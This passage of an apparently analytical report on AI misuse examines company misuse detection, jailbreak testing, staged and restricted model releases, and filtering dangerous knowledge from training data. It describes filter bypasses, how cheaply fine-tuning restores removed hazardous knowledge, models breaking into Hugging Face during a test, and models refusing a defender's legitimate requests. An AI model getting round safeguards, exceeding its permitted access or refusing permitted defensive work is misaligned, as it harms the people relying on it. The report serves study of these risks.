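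The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Losing ChatGPT would have slowed the operators' paperwork, but the centre could have kept publishing. Exposing the operation probably harmed it more than the ban did, since employees and news editors now knew who was behind it.

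An Iranian operation in the same report depended on deceiving editors, using seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles. Closing the operation's accounts did not retract those articles, but publishing the fake names gave editors a reason to retract them.

### How much the companies' reports prove

These reports show that companies detect some serious misuse and act on it, but not what share of serious misuse they detect. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Such cases may exaggerate the danger of the average misuser, and they leave out anyone careful enough to avoid detection.

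A larger sample has some of the same problems. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a score based on the apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second.

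Attackers may well have become more dangerous, since more of them were asking for help with operating inside networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise. They also studied only those accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to classify. If investigators write fuller notes on serious cases, the sample will overrepresent those cases.

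Companies could estimate how many misusers they miss by comparing two independent methods of detection, much as biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose an automated system finds 60 misusers in a month, investigators who cannot see its results find 50, and 20 people are on both lists. The system caught 20 of the investigators' 50, or 40 per cent. If it catches the same share of all misusers, there are 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150. The two methods together found 90, so they missed 60. The real number missed would probably be higher, because someone who is good at hiding from one method is likely to be good at hiding from the other.

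Outsiders can rarely check the cases, but there is independent evidence for parts of some. The researchers who follow Wagner confirmed who ran the African operation, and Microsoft had already described the technique that the apparently Russian spies used against hotel guests. A social media user quoted by The National (2026) therefore went too far in complaining that Anthropic makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them, though a company does have reasons to advertise its vigilance and the power of its models. Some attributions remain less certain. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, links the 2025 espionage case to a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording.

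The companies' statement to Boulanin and colleagues is therefore believable but weak. Companies could detect "many forms" of misuse and still catch only a small share of attempts. The statement also covers misuse that a company detected late, so both the North Korean accounts that never sent a request and the nine-month campaign against Vietnam would count as successes. Publishing how long each attacker used a service before the ban, and how many victims there were by then, would be more informative.

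### What independent testers found

Independent testers can measure safeguards directly because they know about every attempt they make. The UK AI Security Institute has been testing advanced models since November 2023, and it published its first public review of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. Among other things, its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safety rules.

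In earlier tests, the institute's experts needed only minutes to find a way around an AI system's protections. They later needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN (2025). *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025), who works at the institute, gives a similar figure for some models, from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. But the testers eventually defeated the protections of every system they tried.

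Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for someone without the skills, but an intelligence service can easily supply it. A real attacker may face more difficulty than this figure suggests, because the company could ban them during those hours. However, once a method works, anyone can reuse it until the company notices and blocks it, so the figure may also overstate the protection. The tests show that bypassing safeguards has become harder, but they do not measure how many attackers give up.

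The improvement is also uneven. Davies reported that the testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. This gap fits the priorities in companies' safety frameworks, but other kinds of misuse remain much easier.

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attack. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance, and Davies credited the gains to the effort companies put into their defences. A company that wants a safer service therefore has to invest in its defences rather than wait for more capable models. These results come from 2025 models, so they are better evidence of what investment can achieve than of how well any current service would resist attack.

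### What the protections cost other users

Filters also block harmless requests. Company representatives told Boulanin and colleagues that chatbots' filters commonly do this because they react too strongly to certain words. Such errors are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99 per cent of the requests it blocked would be harmless, even though it classified 99 per cent of all requests correctly.

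Filters can also delay answers, because a second AI system often has to check the text. A one-second delay may not matter to someone drafting a letter, but an agent that makes hundreds of requests in a row would take several minutes longer.

Stricter filters block more legitimate work in biology and computer security than in most fields, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Two of the researchers in Anthropic's 2026 cases were using Claude to design or modify toxins. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them to keep beginners away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. The researchers gave largely medical reasons for their work, and related toxins do have medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a filter could not reliably tell legitimate purposes from harmful ones, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities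 only to users it had reason to trust.

The company already does something similar for computer security. Guru and colleagues describe a verification programme that lets defenders keep using its models for work that attackers might also do. Such programmes mean fewer refusals for legitimate specialists, but they favour people at institutions the company recognises. They also give criminals a new target. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. It stole other companies' keys but did not gain access to the model.

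Blocking whole countries is a less targeted measure. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Blocking these institutions would therefore stop more harmless work than potentially dangerous work.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Some providers agree to keep no record of certain customers' requests. A hospital or law firm can have good reason to want this, since thieves can steal stored conversations and governments can demand them. But the platform that served the virologists used such an agreement to hide what its customers were asking. Anthropic now considers some record-keeping necessary to offer help with advanced biology safely. A company could limit the intrusion by deleting most records after a few weeks, but its investigators would then struggle to reconstruct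 an operation like the nine-month campaign against Vietnam.

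## Does delaying or restricting a release give defenders time?

Restricting a powerful AI model can give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get something similar. In 2026 some organisations with their own engineers used this time well, but maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, fixed only a small share of the flaws that AI found for them. The time can also be short. Within 80 days, OpenAI had matched a model that Anthropic was withholding, at least on one hacking test.

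### A method borrowed from computer security

A staged release, in which a few chosen users get a model before everyone else, follows much the same reasoning as coordinated disclosure, the usual way of handling a newly found software flaw. The researcher who finds the flaw tells the software's makers privately, so that they can write a fix, or patch, before criminals learn about it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for defenders, the researcher usually publishes the flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the makers finish one sooner. The deadline puts pressure on the makers to write a patch, and the wait afterwards gives users time to install it.

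The comparison is imperfect. A hacking model can find thousands of flaws, so no single patch makes it safe to release, and programmers keep writing software with new flaws. A researcher also works to a deadline, whereas an AI company decides for itself when to end the restriction. But both methods depend on nobody else making the same discovery in the meantime.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

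OpenAI made staged release famous in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than text from the version published in August (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. The apparent lack of misuse does not show that the delay worked, because propagandists may not have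 wanted a model whose text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity and complained that academics could not study a model they did not have. In August 2019, two recent master's graduates ended OpenAI's lead after about six months by publishing their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The company's best defence was that developers needed to practise cautious release before they built something more dangerous.

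Defenders also had little they could do while GPT-2 was withheld, because no software patch can protect newspapers and voters from fake text. In computer security, defenders can use the withheld model itself to find and fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

### Mythos and the programme for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. For example, Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

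Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wrote that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the programme in early June.

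On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strict filters against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public therefore waited nine weeks after the Mythos announcement for a filtered model of this class.

### When the US government stepped in

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was supposed to be voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which are compulsory, to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way. Anthropic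 had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

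If Anthropic's tests are right, the order gave defenders almost no extra time, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. It did lead Anthropic to train a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. For several days, those organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5.

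OpenAI went through a gentler version of this process. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Quartz (2026) reported that the public got access on 9 July, after the administration approved the wider release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the process as a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve.

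### From withholding models to withholding abilities

In September OpenAI decided to release its Astra model to the public but reserve the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI promised to widen access once it was confident that the model helped defenders without helping attackers too much.

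In July, Google limited a smaller security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners to give these defenders a "head start" (Google DeepMind, 2026). On 30 September it went further and withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

| Model | Who decided | Who got access first | When access widened |
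|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations | About 150 more organisations in June |
| Fable 5 | US government, after Anthropic had released it | Nobody from 12 June | Worldwide on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then the US government | A few Glasswing partners, then nobody from 12 June | Some US organisations on 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 approved customers | To the public on 9 July |
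| Astra's advanced hacking abilities | OpenAI | The US government and selected defenders | In stages, with no fixed date |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | A limited group | Withheld from the public "for now" |

In October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access. Security teams can apply for help with defensive work, for permission to simulate attacks as well, or, in a few cases, for a model with the fewest safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) relays the results of a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The filters stopped ordinary users on every task and defensive users on 46. Users with permission to simulate attacks completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. This is good evidence that a company can give different users different abilities, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could get approved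 by posing as a defender.

### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) appeared 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI did not consider the two models equally dangerous in every respect. In tests against the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself.

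Defenders lose their lead when attackers can use comparable abilities without effective safeguards, for instance by stealing a model, getting past its filters or downloading open weights, which lag behind the best closed models. They can keep it after a second careful company catches up, so eighty days is a better estimate of how long one company can stay ahead of another than of how long defenders have. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now'*.

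There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting the flaws Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Attackers had exploited two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a file-sharing program. VulnCheck took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated.

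The figure could also be low because defenders fixed the worst flaws in time, or because attackers had easier ways in. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out flaws that an attacker found and nobody reported. A fairer test would compare the 442 flaws with others of similar severity in equally popular software.

Restricting a release also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. In July, models broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and one of them had never been released. Hugging Face then found that restrictions on models hindered its defence. It tried to use Anthropic's models against the intrusion, but they refused because the requests looked like hacking, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model.

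### How much defenders repaired

The strongest results come from organisations that could fix their own products. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with a weaker Claude model in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

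By October, Anthropic had reported that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. It based this figure on a survey of some of its partners and believed the true number was much higher. The figure does not measure how many flaws remain unfixed.

Anthropic publishes better figures for open-source software. Its models produce a list of possible flaws, and outside security firms check some of them before anyone writes to the maintainers. Anthropic also sends unchecked findings to maintainers who ask for them. The early counts are archived on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and the later ones are on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

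| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled in five months, but nearly nine in ten of the reported flaws were still unpatched. Maintainers had received some of the reports only recently, and Anthropic may have missed patches that were released without an announcement. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they could not keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only finished patches.

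VulnCheck got a lower figure, 217 fixes, by counting the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic reveals most details there only after the period for private repair ends, which probably explains much of the gap between 217 and 629. Until then, the ledger shows a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. Once the description is published, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the description.

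VulnCheck also cited nearly 1,700 ledger entries marked as duplicates to argue that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The risk is real, but these entries are poor evidence of it, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

Its other criticism is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. The security firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked. The newer service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so flaws may cost less to find, but volunteers have to spend time ruling out false alarms.

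### What a head start is worth

A longer lead and faster patching both increase the share of exposed systems that defenders can patch before a rival matches the withheld model. Suppose the lead lasts six months and defenders patch half of the remaining exposed systems every three months. Half of the systems are still exposed after three months and a quarter after six, so defenders have patched 75 per cent by the time the lead ends. In general, the patched share is 1 − 0.5^(t/h), where t is the length of the lead and h is the time it takes to patch half of what remains.

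| Time to patch half of what remains | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 50% |

Halving the lead from six months to three therefore cuts the patched share from 75 to 50 per cent, as does doubling the patching time from three months to six. An AI company can lengthen the lead only until a rival catches up, so paying for more maintainers may sometimes help more than a longer delay.

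Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly maintainers patch open-source software. If all 629 patches made by November were for the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May, which is a generous assumption, maintainers patched 39 per cent in a little over five months. At that rate, patching half would take about seven and a half months, and a lead of 80 days would be enough to patch about 22 per cent. Counting any unannounced patches or removing duplicates from the May total would raise this estimate. But it counts patches once maintainers have written them, and many users take months to install them.

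The calculation treats all systems alike, but fixing one flaw in a popular browser can protect far more people than fixing a hundred in obscure programs. Patching can also briefly increase the risk to anyone who is slow to update, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. AI models also speed up this work.

Defenders have to limit how fast they patch, because a hurried patch may break the system it was meant to protect and cause an outage. AI-written patches can also introduce security flaws, according to The Hacker News. So someone has to test them, which uses up part of the time gained by delaying or restricting a release.

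### Who gets the head start

Restricted access favours organisations that are already powerful. The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest companies, while a hospital with a small security team had to wait. Anthropic answers that billions of people depend on the partners' software, so they benefit from the repairs without using the model. This is convincing for operating systems and browsers, but the partners' repairs do not help the hospital with a program that a local contractor wrote for it, or with a flaw in how its network is set up.

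When only a few organisations have access, attackers also know which ones to target. Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, warned in SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use such tools become "high-value targets", and that nobody outside can check how they use them. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes rules that partly address these problems in Google's restricted-access programme for defenders: background checks on applicants, a ban on sharing or reselling access, and a requirement to track which employees use the models. These rules make careless use less likely, but they rely on each organisation to protect its own accounts.

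Many critics objected more to the government's role than to the companies' caution. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI cooperated but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. An administration that might own part of one developer should not decide, without published criteria, when that developer's rivals can sell their products.

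There is still a reasonable case for government vetting. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that companies do not, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to declare it safe. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would probably have required officials to check whether weaker models could do the same thing before ordering Anthropic to suspend access.

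Other countries have more reason to worry. They run much of the same software as the United States, yet the June order cut off all foreigners, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Foreign users benefit when an American company repairs a product they share. But a tool that finds flaws to repair also finds flaws to attack, and the US government is among the first users of Astra's full hacking abilities. A rival government could reasonably suspect that the "defenders" are also getting a head start in espionage, and could speed up its own work on such tools. Giving access to organisations from more countries, as Anthropic did in early June, reduces this problem among allies but not between the United States and China.

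Finally, companies can profit from describing their products as dangerous. OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini. Anthropic planned to charge partners who had used up their free credits $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to Mythos Preview, five times what OpenAI charged for Sol. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, was surprised at how little evidence Anthropic offered at the launch and wondered whether the project was mostly marketing.

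There is now outside evidence against part of this suspicion. Mozilla's repairs are real, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, defended the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of public sales in a fast-moving market, though it may have gained attention worth as much. Companies could make their motives easier to judge by announcing at the start which date or test result will end the restriction, which is the part of coordinated disclosure they have so far left out.

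## What happens when models, code and findings are published openly?

A company can widen access to a restricted model later, but it can't narrow access again after publishing the weights, because anyone can then run the model privately, change it and pass it on. The most durable protection so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, but for the models that researchers have studied, undoing this would cost less than $100 in computing. Open models also match the best public closed models within about three to seven months on most measures. A developer who holds something back therefore usually only delays attackers.

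### Why nobody can take a published model back

Weights are files of numbers that a model learned in training. Once a developer posts them, copies spread to private computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists abilities the developer then permanently loses, including monitoring for misuse, repairing weak safeguards, banning users and withdrawing the model.

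Someone who downloads a model can run it without the company's filters. The model's weights still include its training to refuse harmful requests, but that training mostly changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so further training can bring that knowledge out again. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, review earlier experiments and report that this takes very little computing. A developer can also forbid harmful uses in the licence, but it would have to find the offender to enforce the terms, and they will not deter a foreign intelligence service.

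Published code and written findings are as hard to take back as model weights, but they usually help an attacker less. Someone with a model's training code still needs data, computing power and skill to train it, whereas published weights are already trained.

People often call openly published models, code and findings "open source", though the formal definition is stricter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a developer's own account of what it removed from the data.

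### How publication norms developed

AI researchers have traditionally published papers and code quickly so that others could check the work and build on it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), written by 26 people from universities, companies and civil society, asked researchers to reconsider this practice. It also asked them to let the risk of misuse influence what they worked on, and to contact the people affected when they could foresee harm.

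Brundage and colleagues named several ideas to explore, without deciding how open AI research should be. Researchers could assess the risks before publishing in especially sensitive fields, or share some results only with trusted organisations. Another idea was "central access licensing", in which customers use an AI system through its owner's service without receiving the system itself. Most people now use advanced AI this way, although companies probably chose it at least as much to earn money as to prevent misuse.

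Many of these ideas came from computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned that comparing AI with computer security could mislead. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, who can patch it, but AI misuse often exploits people or institutions, which nobody can patch. On this view, the decision to publish depends on whether a defence exists and how fast it can spread.

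The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). Researchers should disclose more about the possible effects of their work and make it normal to discuss them. Research leaders should look for harmful consequences earlier, and praise staff who find them. Conferences and journals should widen their criteria for peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

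These recommendations are sensible, but none specifies how dangerous work must be before a researcher should withhold it. They also depend heavily on peer review, which often comes too late and which companies can avoid.

### Options between openness and secrecy

A developer who is worried about a result does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What others receive | Main weakness |
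|---|---|---|
| Omit details | The finding, without everything needed to repeat it | Skilled people may work out the rest |
| Reduce functions | A smaller model, or one without certain abilities | Someone may restore the missing abilities |
| Vet recipients | The full work, for approved people only | One recipient can leak it to everyone |
| Delay | The full work, after a wait | Defenders may not be ready when the wait ends |

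Vetting users works better for a hosted model than for released weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later.

Delay is most useful when defenders have something to fix, and even a short delay can matter. Firefox's developers work in public, so a security fix can appear in the browser's code before users receive the update. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could reduce this risk without closing their code by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

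### A drug-discovery program that proposed poisons

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins describe the best-known case of researchers withholding details. Urbina and Ekins worked at a small American company whose software proposes new molecules for medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on new technologies and chemical and biological weapons, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead.

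In less than six hours, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria. They included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than known ones.

Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and some of the molecules may be impossible to make. Making and spreading the others would be hard, and anyone who could do it would have little need for a new poison, since the structure of the nerve agent VX has been public for decades.

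The researchers published an account of the experiment but withheld the list of new molecules and the adapted software, so readers couldn't simply pick a candidate from the results. Withholding them couldn't stop a skilled chemist from repeating the exercise, because similar software was freely available and the paper had made the idea more widely known. The researchers acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

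Publishing the account was still reasonable. Specialists could have had the same idea, but many developers of drug-discovery software had apparently never considered it, including the authors before the conference invited them. The authors suggested that developers could offer such models through a controlled service and share the code and data on request. That would keep out casual users but would not restrict software that was already public.

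### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training.

Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising during this extra training, though nobody had intended this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then ran its in-house test, in which a model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives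 the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek | 85.7% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is valuable because companies rarely publish a model's results with and without a safeguard. Removing some of the model's ability to break software doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released version kept 83 per cent of the improvement over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points). This is probably because breaking software takes many of the same skills as writing it, so Moonshot could not have removed much more of the ability without making the product worse for the programmers it was meant for.

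Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the published model on simulated company networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) describes Kimi as the first open model to reach that level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on one network Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. The networks had no human defenders, and neither model completed the attack on the hardest one.

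The result is still worrying. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners on 9 June, and 148 days later Moonshot published the weights of a model with comparable hacking ability. The institute did not test the version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal, so its results do not show how much the removal reduced the risk.

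Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with other companies' models. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier adds that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

This principle is better than none, but the limit rises whenever a closed company releases a stronger model, however dangerous that model is. It also treats filtered and unfiltered models as equivalent, even though an attacker blocked by Anthropic's filters gains a new ability when a slightly weaker model appears without them. Three months is also a short time for defenders if, as Anthropic's figures suggest, maintainers of open-source software need more than seven months to patch half of the flaws reported to them.

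The Chinese government may eventually set a firmer limit. In October it proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The effect on Moonshot would depend largely on whether officials treated published weights as an export.

### How long does the protection last?

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested removal on dual-use biology, a subject that is easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. It describes language models trained on text that had been filtered to remove this material. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on general tests, but they did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, or about 300 million tokens, designed to restore the missing knowledge, whereas refusal training can fail after a few hundred steps.

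That is a large technical improvement, but its practical benefit is small. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reverse the protection in the largest of these models would cost less than $100. This excludes finding suitable data and learning how to train a model, which would still stop many people. The largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If the cost rose in proportion to size, reversing the protection in a model as large as K3 would cost about $20,000. That is a crude extrapolation, but an intelligence service could afford many times as much.

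Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may therefore be most useful against unskilled people, who worry biosecurity specialists mainly because there are so many of them. A beginner who downloads the model and asks it questions will get worse answers, but a well-funded laboratory can restore the knowledge or may already have it.

Another technique concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before publication. The developer can then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted users. This would suit vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge as an attacker. However, people who download the reduced model might still be able to train the knowledge back in.

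### Models that work with proteins

Chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon, and so could some of the specialised models that biologists use. These models learn from the sequences of proteins or genes much as chatbots learn from text. They can predict how a mutation will change a protein, or help design a new one. Their developers usually publish the weights, and because the models are much smaller than chatbots, other people can easily modify them.

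Some developers have removed data on viruses from their models' training data as a precaution. Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and humans, and ESM3-open was trained without many viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this works by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on everything else. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though the uncertainty was wide (13 to 60 per cent).

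Further training restored almost all of the lost performance. Computing for the largest model cost between $47 and $79. The training also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone interested in viruses.

The protection was also uneven. Most of the loss in predicting mutations came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza, possibly because the unfiltered models were not very good at influenza and filtering tended to do more damage where a model had been strong. A developer who reports only an average could therefore give a false impression of safety. It would be better to publish separate results for the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic.

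Someone with a better prediction about a mutation is still far from having a weapon, because they face the same practical problems that caused most of the beginners in the Massachusetts laboratory trial to fail. The models would help trained virologists more than beginners, and trained virologists are also more likely to be able to undo the filtering.

### How far behind are open models?

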